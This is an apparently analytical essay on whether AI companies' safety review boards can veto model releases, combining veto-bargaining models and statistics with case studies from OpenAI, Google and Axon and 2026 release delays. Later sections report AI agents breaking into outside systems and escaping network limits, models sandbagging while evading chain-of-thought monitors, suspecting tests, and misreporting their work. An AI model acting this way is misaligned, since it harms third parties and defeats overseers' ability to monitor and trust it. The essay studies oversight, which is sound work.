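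If Congress isn't sure which president it faces, it can play safe with 0.5 or gamble on 1. The gamble is worthwhile if the chance of facing the cautious president is below one half, and if Congress loses, the president vetoes. Vetoes in this model come from uncertainty about the president, so they are a poor guide to his power.

On this view, an influential safety body would veto releases mainly when developers misjudged what it would accept. They might misjudge this because the body is new, its standards are vague, or a model poses a problem the body has not faced before. AI companies' frameworks are loosely worded, so developers have plenty of room to misjudge. This makes a record of zero vetoes slightly more surprising for a powerful body, unless developers learn in private conversations what it will accept.

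The model also shows why an absence of overrides is not reassuring. The president in the model never vetoes a bill when he knows Congress has the votes to override him. Reviewers who expect management to overrule them may similarly decide not to object. In that case a low *h* also lowers *d*, and the company's files would contain no objections and no overrides, just as they would if every AI model had been fine.

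Some vetoes are meant to build a reputation. When Congress can pass another bill, a president may veto one he prefers to current law so that Congress will think him tougher and make a better offer. A new safety body could block a borderline release early on for the same reason. Its first-year record would then be a poor guide to how often it meant to use its veto.

The models have fit the data reasonably well, and Cameron and McCarty report that the few studies that tested them carefully have repeatedly supported them. But they also describe a study by Gilmour, which found that newspaper coverage had predicted most of the presidential vetoes he examined. That is hard to explain if vetoes come from Congress misjudging the president. Gilmour took this as evidence for a "blame game", in which Congress deliberately sends the president a bill he will reject in order to make him look extreme to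 voters. Another paper tested two models against the rate at which Congress overrides vetoes and concluded that they performed poorly. Cameron (2012), in *Vetoes, Bargaining, and Boundary Conditions*, replied that the tests were at fault. Uncertainty probably explains some vetoes but not all of them.

### What 20 clean reviews can tell anyone

Companies release too few large models for a record of zero vetoes to mean much. Suppose a safety body has reviewed 20 submissions and vetoed none. If its true veto rate were 14%, it would still have about a 5% chance of vetoing none of the 20 (0.86^20 ≈ 0.049). At 95% confidence, the record is therefore compatible with any veto rate up to about 14%, or one in seven.

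Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thorough the search for side effects was, how many patients the trial studied and for how long. For samples larger than 30, it recommends the "rule of three", which sets the upper limit on the side effect rate at 3 divided by the number of patients. By that rule, a board would need about 300 reviews without a veto to exclude a veto rate above 1%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives a formula for other confidence levels. Someone who accepts 80% confidence could lower the limit for 20 reviews to about 8%.

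The strength of a zero-veto record also depends on the share of releases the board reviewed. *Missing data as data* compares two cities with no reported burglaries, one where 99% of people have reported and one where only 10% have, and finds the zero much more reassuring in the first. Similarly, 20 reviews without a veto mean more at a company that released 20 models than at one that released 200. The reviews may also overlap. If five of them cover versions of one model, the company has closer to 16 independent results than 20.

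When an event is rare, people should expect to see zero cases whether or not it can happen. A study of liver cancer, *Normal-Tissue Absence, Rather Than Cross-Patient Prevalence, Limits a Fixed Splice-Junction Panel*, shows how much this can matter. It examines a kind of pipeline that treats a molecule as specific to the disease if it does not turn up in samples of normal tissue. Requiring enough samples to support each absence cut the number of candidates from 981 to 8 under one of the study's criteria.

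Even with a limit on the veto rate, estimating how likely it is that the body has power requires comparing how well each explanation predicts the record. Suppose a powerless body vetoes 1% of submissions, perhaps because management occasionally wants a delay anyway and lets the reviewers order it, and an influential body vetoes 2%. The powerless body then has an 82% chance of issuing no vetoes in 20 submissions, and the influential body has a 67% chance. A record of no vetoes therefore favours the powerless explanation by only about 1.2 to 1. Someone who thought the two explanations equally likely should raise the probability that the body is powerless from 50% to 55%.

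At these rates, it would take about 227 reviews without a veto to reach odds of 10 to 1. A single veto among the 20 would also be weak evidence, favouring the influential body by about 1.6 to 1.

What a record of zero vetoes shows depends heavily on the assumed veto rates. Someone who finds the record damning could argue that an influential body would veto 10% of submissions and a powerless one would veto none, in which case 20 clean reviews favour the powerless explanation by about 8 to 1. But a 10% rate assumes that developers regularly submit faulty models to a body they know will stop them. If a weak body vetoes more often than an influential one, as in the example where a fix cost 2, the clean record favours the influential body instead. Zero vetoes should therefore probably move people slightly towards thinking the body is powerless, but even the direction is uncertain without knowing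 how developers behave.

### Staged vetoes, easy cases and other omissions

Some vetoes are staged for publicity, but the formula assumes that a veto means the reviewers found a real fault and management reluctantly obeyed. Cameron and McCarty describe models with "publicity stunts", such as a president vetoing a bill when Congress is certain to override him. An AI company could do this less obviously by letting its safety body block a minor product that few people wanted, then announcing the veto. It could also credit the body with a delay that management had already chosen for commercial reasons. Either would add to the veto count without showing that management would accept an objection it didn't want.

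The company may also send its reviewers only the easy cases. Suppose it releases 100 models, ten of them faulty, and all ten faulty models bypass review. The safety body reviews the other 90 and approves them all. Calculated from its files, *u* is zero, which looks like strong upstream influence even though all ten faulty models reached customers.

What counts as a fault can also change. If OpenAI relaxed its requirements in response to a rival's release, as its rules allow, *u* would fall even if developers changed nothing. Reviewers can also mistakenly block a sound release. The formula omits these false alarms, so an overcautious committee with real power could issue more vetoes than *u* × *d* × *h* predicts.

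The largest omission from a veto count is probably the changes companies make in response to objections. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group mostly objects by recommending stronger safeguards. If the developers add them in time, the launch goes ahead on schedule without a veto, even though the company has obeyed an objection. A log of such changes would be better evidence than the number of vetoes, partly because there should be more changes than vetoes.

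### Which factor each side disputes

People who think the review is for show claim that *h* or *d* is low. People who credit the reviewers with early influence think *d* and *h* are both high and *u* is low as a result. Those who distrust veto counts point out that the product alone can't distinguish these cases.

The two sides could agree that *u* is low but disagree about why. Removing the safety body would raise *u* only if developers had been fixing faults because they expected it to object.

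The timing of the review, which is disputed, affects all three numbers. A late review gives the reviewers less time to find a fault, which lowers *d*. It also makes a delay more painful for management, which probably lowers *h*. Late fixes cost more, so developers are more likely to take a risk, which raises *u*.

If reviewers have never objected, nobody can calculate *h*, because management has had nothing to obey or refuse.

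## What happened when reviewers objected or were bypassed

Only a few publicly known cases bear on how often companies obey their reviewers, and most come from OpenAI. In several, the reviewers never got as far as objecting, because the company went ahead with the model without them or an executive said it could. These cases don't strictly count towards the hold rate, but they show how a safety body can lose its influence before anyone overrules it.

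### OpenAI and Microsoft's shared board

In 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of Bing on users in India without approval from the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) it shared with OpenAI. The search engine ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, described the test to the New York Times in June 2024. The Office of Senator Warren (2024) noted in a letter to Sam Altman that August that Microsoft had first denied using GPT-4 in the test and then admitted it.

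Microsoft's GPT-4 test in India looks like a plain bypass, but it would be worse if OpenAI had advised against it. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), which summarises a New Yorker investigation, reports that it had. Microsoft would then have known that its partner objected and gone ahead anyway, which is close to an override. But according to the same summary, OpenAI's leadership was unaware of the test at the time, so the advice would have had to come from lower in the company. Madhyamam's details call for some caution, because it also dates Microsoft's admission to 2026, two years too late.

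Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman hadn't mentioned it. Kokotajlo said that the DSB itself found out from reports of Bing behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider release. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, told the New Yorker that the incident was "kind of completely ignored". But TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists it among the red flags that led the directors to fire Altman in November 2023.

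Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI readiness team, testified about the test in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. She said the model hadn't presented a huge risk, but she was concerned about the precedent. She wanted the company to have a process that people reliably followed by the time its models became more powerful. Her concern seems right, because the review is supposed to determine whether a model is harmless, and a company that skips it whenever it thinks a model is harmless is relying on an untested assumption.

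In her letter, Warren asked OpenAI for a detailed account of every time a product had bypassed its safety procedures. She also asked who could veto a release and when someone else could overrule the veto. She requested a reply by 22 August 2024. OpenAI does not appear to have published such an account, which would have answered many questions outsiders still have.

Late in 2022, Altman told the directors that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Director Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey's book. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, citing Ronan Farrow of the New Yorker, adds that Toner had asked for documentation and that the unapproved features were the most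 controversial.

McCauley described what seems to be the same episode in a deposition for the Musk case. According to Courthouse News, she said Altman claimed the DSB had tested and reviewed three variants of ChatGPT, when it had reviewed only one. In Hagey's version, the DSB may have reviewed the other two and declined to approve them, which would be an objection, while in McCauley's it hadn't reviewed them at all. It is also unclear whether OpenAI released those features without approval, so the episode could have been a veto, a bypass or a review that was still pending.

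Altman may have been misinformed about the DSB's decisions rather than dishonest. Either way, the directors depended on the chief executive to tell them what the DSB had decided, and one of them discovered the mistake because she asked to see the paperwork. OpenAI's current rules leave its board committee similarly dependent on management.

### A review that went ahead

The third DSB case dates from 2023, when OpenAI was preparing to release a new model. The New Yorker identified it as GPT-4 Turbo, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time, said in a video deposition that Altman had told her the legal department thought the model didn't need to go to the DSB. The court watched the deposition on 6 May 2026. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she replied "no" when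 a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth.

Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who ran the legal department. Exame's *Ex-CTO da OpenAI diz em tribunal que Sam Altman mentiu* (2026) quotes her as saying that Kwon's account and Altman's "were not the same thing". She said she then made sure the DSB reviewed the model.

Murati, a senior executive, treated the DSB's review as something OpenAI couldn't skip, even though Altman, the chief executive, had told her it could. This is some of the best public evidence that the DSB had authority, but also that its authority was fragile, because it depended on Murati doubting Altman's claim and being senior enough to check it. A product manager might well have taken his word for it.

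The testimony does not change the hold rate. The DSB had not objected to anything when Murati intervened, and it isn't publicly known what the board found when it reviewed the model or whether it asked for changes.

Murati has since founded a rival AI company, which gives her a possible reason to criticise Altman. But she testified under oath and had publicly supported his return in 2023, so she isn't an obviously hostile witness. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that OpenAI's general response to the lawsuit was that Musk wanted to undermine a competitor of his company, xAI. Even if he did, that has little bearing on whether Murati's account is accurate.

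According to the New Yorker, Murati sent memos to Altman and the directors soon after this exchange, and the directors fired him shortly afterward. This was an escalation in a loose sense, though it concerned the chief executive's honesty more than any one model, and it failed within days. McCauley testified, according to TechCrunch, that the board reversed course once employees began to side with Altman and Microsoft worked to restore him. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats. OpenAI has rebuilt its oversight since then, but employees probably concluded from the episode that the chief executive would win an open conflict with the board.

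### Google's reviewers and Bard

Google's launch of its chatbot Bard is better evidence about the hold rate because the reviewers did object. The New York Times reported in April 2023 that two members of a group that reviewed Google's AI products had recommended against the launch that March because they thought Bard would produce inaccurate and dangerous statements. According to the Times, Jen Gennai, the group's director, removed their recommendation from the review document and played down the severity of the risks. Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March.

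Gennai disputed this. She told the Times that Bard was an experiment, so the reviewers weren't supposed to say whether it should go ahead. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks they had left out. In a statement to Bloomberg, she said she had passed the analysis to senior leaders, who approved a limited launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

If the Times is right, Gennai overrode the reviewers by editing their objection before it reached the people who could act on it. Those people could then truthfully say that they had never rejected a recommendation against the launch. A record containing only the final document would show an ordinary approval. According to Gennai, the reviewers had exceeded their role and she escalated the substance of their concerns.

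Google also said that it had launched Bard as a limited experiment because of these debates. If that is true, the reviewers, who had wanted no launch, partly succeeded. The hold rate can't reflect partial success because it counts each objection as either obeyed or not. Estimating it from real cases would require deciding how large a concession counts as obedience, and Google and the two reviewers would presumably disagree about that.

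Competition may explain why the objection had so little effect, since a review group can't do much when its employer has just decided to lower the standard it applies. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, note that after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google announced it would "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to take.

### Axon's ethics board and the Taser drone

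Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an ethics board of outside experts whose advice was not binding. In spring 2022, the board voted eight to four against a pilot study in which police would have used drones armed with Tasers. A gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, on 24 May. On 2 June, Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings.

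Nine board members publicly resigned within days. Schuett and colleagues write that Axon made its announcement without consulting the board. This is consistent with the vote, because the members had voted on a limited trial by police and Axon then announced a broader plan for schools that it hadn't put to them. Axon therefore overrode their advice on the drone and bypassed them on its use in schools. Schuett and colleagues say the board had eleven members, although the vote implies at least twelve at the time.

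Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, paused the project as the members were resigning. He said the drone was an idea rather than a product and that he had wanted to start a public discussion. The resignations seem to have had more effect than the vote, though the pause also followed loud outside criticism, which may have contributed.

Axon ignored the board's formal advice but yielded when its members used their only threat, which was to leave and explain why, so it's hard to say whether this counts as an obeyed objection. The members could only do this once. Axon later set up a new council that advises on a limited number of products, and Schuett and colleagues consider the original board effectively discontinued.

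The members could also afford to resign because they had other careers. An employee who reviews models for an AI company may have to give up a salary and shares to make the same protest. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees risked losing their vested shares if they criticised the company, according to Warren's letter. OpenAI then said it would stop using and enforcing these terms.

### The outside advisers on adult mode

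In October 2025, OpenAI appointed eight outside experts on well-being and AI to a council with a similar advisory role. The company said it remained responsible for its decisions. The same day, Altman announced that verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT.

The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that the council's members had unanimously opposed this "adult mode" at a meeting in January. They worried that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that children would get access. OpenAI still kept working on the feature. In March it postponed the launch, saying that other work mattered to more users. The Financial Times later reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely.

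The advisers eventually got what they had asked for, but it is unclear whether they changed management's mind. OpenAI publicly explained the delay as a matter of priorities, and the feature had other critics, including some inside the company. Management may have had commercial reasons that would have led it to the same decision without the advisers. If their objections did change the decision, saying so could have encouraged future objections, but OpenAI might have preferred not to admit that it had nearly launched something every one of them opposed.

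### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026, the date given in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. None of the three appears to have sat on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) or its board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Their work was closer to the kind of evidence these bodies rely on.

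The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times ran as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. During the summer, some people at AI companies were discussing model designs that would reason for longer while writing down fewer of their steps. Researchers read these written steps, known as the chain of thought, to catch misbehaving models. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni circulated it in an OpenAI chat channel that included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

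By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He said he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, which would make it an escalation. He also said he gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it.

Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI. METR was investigating how OpenAI's agents had broken into the software company Hugging Face in July, and it had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. Korbak said he had complained internally that METR might not get enough access. OpenAI said its vice-president for research and safety, Mia Glaese, wanted to make sure outsiders couldn't see the company's intellectual property.

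On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its investigators called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. They found that some of them had used disappearing messages to talk to Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same time and dismissed them.

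The researchers deny leaking anything, as does Greenblatt. Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI told him he was being fired because of how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He added that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said his exit call was about speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation that he had leaked company secrets. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he called the dismissals pretextual.

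Wang said OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She had access for recruiting, had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier, and opened a sensitive message by mistake in September. She said she reported this immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, which makes it harder to see what Wang did wrong.

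OpenAI says the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns. In a 9 October statement, which Financial Express reproduced, its research leaders said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". They described a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed, and said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The spokeswoman said OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that its use wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes the company as finding a "pattern of misconduct", which the company didn't detail.

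OpenAI's version has some support. According to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of 'chilling' safety efforts*, the researchers themselves wrote in their letter that nearly 400 OpenAI employees signed a petition in July for an industry-wide slowdown. There are no reports of OpenAI dismissing the rest of them. A company with valuable designs would ordinarily want to know who discusses them on an app that deletes messages. OpenAI may also have legal reasons to withhold details about former employees.

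The vagueness of the accusations and the researchers' backgrounds support their version. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni and Korbak had led a well-known paper on monitoring the chain of thought. OpenAI had also dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak that he disputed. Outsiders can't tell whether the researchers' version is right without the investigation's findings. Balesni said part of him hoped it was only a badly run investigation, mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep.

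The researchers published a letter on 8 October to OpenAI's directors, the SSC, the SAG and another advisory council. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, to let its researchers keep talking openly with outside experts, and to set clear rules for such contacts. They wrote that the dismissals had left former colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

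OpenAI's management said it agreed with the recommendations. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, welcomed this but pointed out that OpenAI would have expressed support whether or not it meant it. He also thought the promised openness needed rules that employees could trust. OpenAI later said it had run a pilot in which METR and Redwood researchers worked inside the company to assess its safety systems, though METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. Neither the SSC nor the SAG appears to have answered the letter in public.

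Schuett and colleagues suggested in 2023 that an ethics board could protect employees who report safety problems if they trusted it and it was independent of management. The SAG is a poor fit for that role because management appoints it. The SSC is a better fit, but the public letter reached it after the researchers had lost their jobs.

The dispute probably affects the objection rate more than the hold rate. OpenAI dismissed the researchers without publicly rejecting anything they had asked for. But the SAG works from staff reports, and if Korbak is right that his former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns, some of those reports will leave concerns out. The SAG would then object less often, which would make its record look more harmonious.

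### How these cases reached the public

| Case | The reviewers' position | Who decided | What followed | How it became known | Company's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | The DSB had not approved it | Microsoft | The test went ahead | A former employee told the press in 2024 | Microsoft denied it, then admitted it |
| Three GPT-4 features, late 2022 | The DSB had approved or reviewed only one | Unclear | Toner found the discrepancy | Press accounts, then a deposition | OpenAI attacked the motives for the lawsuit |
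| New OpenAI model, 2023 | The DSB had not yet reviewed it | Murati | The review took place | Press accounts, then a deposition | The same |
| Bard, 2023 | Two reviewers opposed the launch | Senior leaders at Google | A limited launch | Press reports within weeks | Reviewers had no say on launch; debates led to limits |
| Taser drone, 2022 | The board voted 8–4 against a pilot | Axon's management | Announcement, resignations, pause | The members resigned publicly | The drone was only an idea |
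| Adult mode, 2026 | The advisers unanimously objected | OpenAI's management | Delay, then shelving | Press report | Other work had priority |
| Dismissed researchers, 2026 | They wanted models that people can monitor, and outside audits | OpenAI's management | Dismissal; the company endorsed their requests | Press report, then their letter | They mishandled information |

Reviewers clearly objected to a product in only three cases: Bard, the Taser drone and adult mode. Management initially continued with all three but later stopped two of them. Calculating a rate from these cases would be a mistake, partly because there are only three.

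Overrides become public because they make people angry enough to talk to a reporter, resign or testify. If a committee asks for a stronger filter and the developers build it, nobody has anything to leak. Suppose that reviewers object 100 times, and management complies with 80 of the objections and overrides 20. If the public hears about 30% of the overrides and 2% of the objections that management complied with, it will learn of six overrides and one or two cases where management complied. It would estimate that management complies with about 21% of objections, when the true figure is 80%.

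More generally, the ratio of obeyed to overridden objections in the public record equals the true ratio times the chance that an obeyed objection becomes public, divided by the same chance for an overridden one. In the example, the true ratio is 4 and an obeyed objection is one-fifteenth as likely to become public, so the public ratio is about 0.27. Nobody knows how these chances compare at real companies, so nobody can calculate the hold rate from the table.

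Murati's case shows how compliance with safety review stays out of public view. The public learned of the DSB's review only because Altman had allegedly tried to avoid it. If he had sent the model to the DSB, the review would have been routine and no lawyer would have questioned a witness about it under oath.

Some pressures work in the other direction. A company may publicise an objection it obeyed if this makes it look responsible, and agreements that punish former employees for criticism keep overrides secret. These pressures probably don't cancel the main bias, but they make its size harder to estimate.

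The table also contains far more about OpenAI than about its competitors. OpenAI has had a boardroom crisis and has been the subject of a book, a long magazine investigation and a lawsuit in which former executives had to answer questions. Meta's absence from the table may only mean that nobody has sued it over this. This bias affects how common overrides seem, but Microsoft's admission still shows that at least one model skipped its review.

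Much of the evidence also became public late. Kokotajlo described the India test about two years after it took place, and Murati testified more than two years after the conversation she described. If management at any AI company overrode its reviewers in 2026, the public may not find out until 2028 or later.

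## The delayed and cancelled releases of 2026 and who decided them

In 2026, OpenAI paused some of its work on a new model, halted parts of its training twice and cancelled a release, citing safety each time. Anthropic and Meta also held models back. These could be the vetoes that seemed to be missing from the record, but a delay is a veto only if a safety body decided on it and the company obeyed. In their announcements, the companies mostly wrote that "we" decided, which doesn't show whether a safety body made the decision.

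### The pause in work on Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It had concluded this the night before, after several days of tests, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company said it was pausing internal work with Astra that did not yet meet new security controls. The controls included isolated test environments, limits on network access and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent.

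The announcement mentions neither the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) nor the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). This is slightly surprising, because the Preparedness Framework makes the SAG responsible for determining whether a model has crossed a threshold. The group may well have met that night, but a few executives could also have reached the conclusion without it, since the framework allows management to do so.

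Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that the framework required the slowdown. If so, the people who applied the framework had less to decide than it seems, and whoever wrote it deserves part of the credit. But OpenAI had started to slow down before it reached its conclusion about Astra. Earlier that week, Michael Dalton, a member of its technical staff, told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

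It is hard to say how long the pause delayed Astra. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the announcement, but it had never published an earlier release date. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said only that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release.

The decision to launch is better documented. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards, an internal Safeguards Report informed the SAG's "recommendation" and the leadership's "determination that these safeguards are sufficient" for a public launch. So the SAG reviewed Astra and management made the final decision, as the framework prescribes. This account doesn't mention the SSC.

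OpenAI's sentence is also ambiguous. It could mean that the SAG and management both found the safeguards sufficient, or that management found them sufficient after the SAG made an unspecified recommendation, possibly one that management overrode.

Testing gave OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) grounds to object. OpenAI's researchers told Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge without getting caught. A monitor that read the models' chain of thought caught Sol nearly every time and Astra less than 11% of the time. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that tried to underperform in secret. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but the institute had too little time to complete some of its planned tests.

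OpenAI replied in the card that most of these worrying findings came from tests where researchers had told Astra to evade monitors, and that in other tests it broke safety restrictions less often than Sol did. A sensible committee could have accepted this answer or asked for another month of testing, but outsiders don't know whether the SAG did either.

OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers at first. This would count as a modification if the SAG had required it. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* quotes research vice-president Amelia Glaese and researcher Fouad Matin speaking for the company, but does not quote either of them on who asked for the limit.

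### The halts in training

OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI said it used the time to improve isolation, network controls and monitoring. It then resumed smaller work under stricter rules, but held back larger runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for good results, until it had set higher safety standards for them. On 28 August it restarted the large run it had paused, though it was still holding back some smaller experiments.

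OpenAI again described the halts as its own decisions and mentioned neither the SAG nor the SSC. The omission is less significant than it was in August because the framework's reviews mainly cover deployment. The halts show that someone at OpenAI could stop expensive work for safety reasons, but that person could easily have been the chief executive, who can stop a training run without a committee.

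A second halt followed in September, after an agent in training got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions on the 20th and queried a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitoring system alerted the company after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then suspended training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes the company's promise to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which doesn't specify who has to be confident.

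According to the system card, the monitoring system for Astra models pages staff, who can shut down a piece of work if they think it necessary. If the same arrangement covered the September run, an on-call engineer may have stopped it. That would be a real power to stop dangerous work, but one held by staff rather than a committee.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects, according to the version of the article that Mint published. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also exceeded its authority by continuing tasks without asking permission and sometimes turning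 to outside tools when this might be unsafe.

These faults were partly a side effect of an improvement. OpenAI wanted models that were less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task got difficult, and GPT-6.1 gave up less often. But a model that keeps going when a task is difficult may also be less likely to stop and ask. Jain described this as a trade-off and said the model didn't quite meet OpenAI's standard.

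The Journal wrote that "the company decided" against the launch. Both the Journal and Beaumont trace the concerns to OpenAI's own researchers. Neither they nor CBS News mentions the SAG or the SSC. Jain's job makes SAG membership plausible, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a list of the group's members.

Several things could have happened inside OpenAI. The SAG may have seen the test results and recommended against the launch, and management may have agreed, which would be a veto. Jain's team may have withdrawn the model before the formal review because it expected the SAG to object. That would be upstream influence, and the SAG's files would contain no objection. Or management may have listened to the researchers without considering the SAG.

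The faults also weren't clearly within the SAG's remit, since the Preparedness Framework doesn't automatically cover a model that misleads its users about its work. However, GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, where OpenAI's safeguards must address harm from a model acting without permission as well as human misuse. If the successor was at least as capable and acted without permission more often, the SAG had good grounds to object.

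It is unclear whether OpenAI permanently cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Journal called the release scrapped, while Beaumont called it delayed. InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026) reported that OpenAI would do more reinforcement learning on the same base model and build new GPT-6 models from it, while researchers looked for the causes of the faults. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), the company published a document the next day that described GPT-6.1 as postponed to allow more time to meet its safety criteria.

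If GPT-6.2 came from the same base, customers got an improved version of the model two to seven weeks late. That looks more like a release delayed for changes than a refusal.

| OpenAI's decision | Who spoke for the company | SAG or SSC mentioned | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause in some Astra work, 7 August | An unsigned post | Neither | Work resumed once it met the controls |
| Two-week training halt after the Hugging Face breach | An unsigned post | Neither | The largest run restarted on 28 August |
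| Launch of GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | The system card | The SAG made a recommendation; leadership decided | Release, with limits on cyber features |
| Training halt after 20 September | Company statements | Neither | OpenAI said it would wait for more safeguards |
| Cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Jain | Neither | GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

OpenAI publicly mentioned its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) in connection with only one decision, which was to release a model. This may just reflect the type of document, since a system card has a section on the framework's procedures and a blog post about a pause doesn't. Still, if OpenAI wanted people to believe in the SAG, it had several chances to say that the group had stopped a release.

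### A veto built into the procedure

During the work on Astra, OpenAI introduced blocking evaluations of alignment, the extent to which a model does what people want it to do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", and the system card adds that OpenAI restricts use of an Astra model for a period before making it widely available to its staff as a coding agent.

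In an ordinary review, the company releases a model unless somebody objects and management listens. With a blocking test, the company can't release the model until it passes, so a reviewer who worries about annoying the engineers doesn't have to raise anything. In the earlier formula, the objection rate *d* becomes the chance that the test fails a faulty model, and the hold rate *h* is 100% as long as nobody can waive the result.

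This moves the power to whoever writes the tests, sets the pass mark and grants exceptions. OpenAI's description of the process doesn't identify these people or the tests. Suppose, purely as an example, that one of them resembled a test in the system card in which a model meets a warning or a locked door during office work. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64% of trials and Astra in 19%. A limit of 10% would have blocked both models, and a limit of 25% would have let Astra through. (The test mostly covers low-stakes situations, so 19% is less alarming than it sounds.)

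The value of a blocking test also depends on how well it finds faults. OpenAI's researchers simulated Astra doing tasks that OpenAI staff had given to coding agents. In about 9% of these simulated tasks, Astra's reasoning showed that it suspected it was being tested, compared with under 3% for Sol. A model that behaves better when it suspects it is being tested may pass a test it should fail. In a later revision of the card, OpenAI cautioned that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

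Developers can also retrain a model and test it again. If a faulty model has a 20% chance of passing each time, and developers make only superficial changes between tests, the chance that it passes at least once in five independent attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A rule that blocks models that fail would then mostly delay them. The rule works much better if developers must find the cause of a failure, as OpenAI said it would for GPT-6.1.

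It is unclear whether GPT-6.1 Astra went through this process. Jain said OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company as well, but has an "extremely high bar" for the ones it ships. The model may therefore have passed the internal test but failed a harder one for release.

### Other reasons to delay a model

OpenAI had good reasons to hold back GPT-6.1 even if its safety bodies had no influence. In September, after the Hugging Face breach, it emerged that OpenAI's agents had also got into Australian government systems without authorisation. Its president was due at a White House meeting about AI the day after the cancellation. It would have been a bad week to launch a model known to exceed its authority. If GPT-6.1 had then broken into something, OpenAI would have had to explain why it ignored its own researchers.

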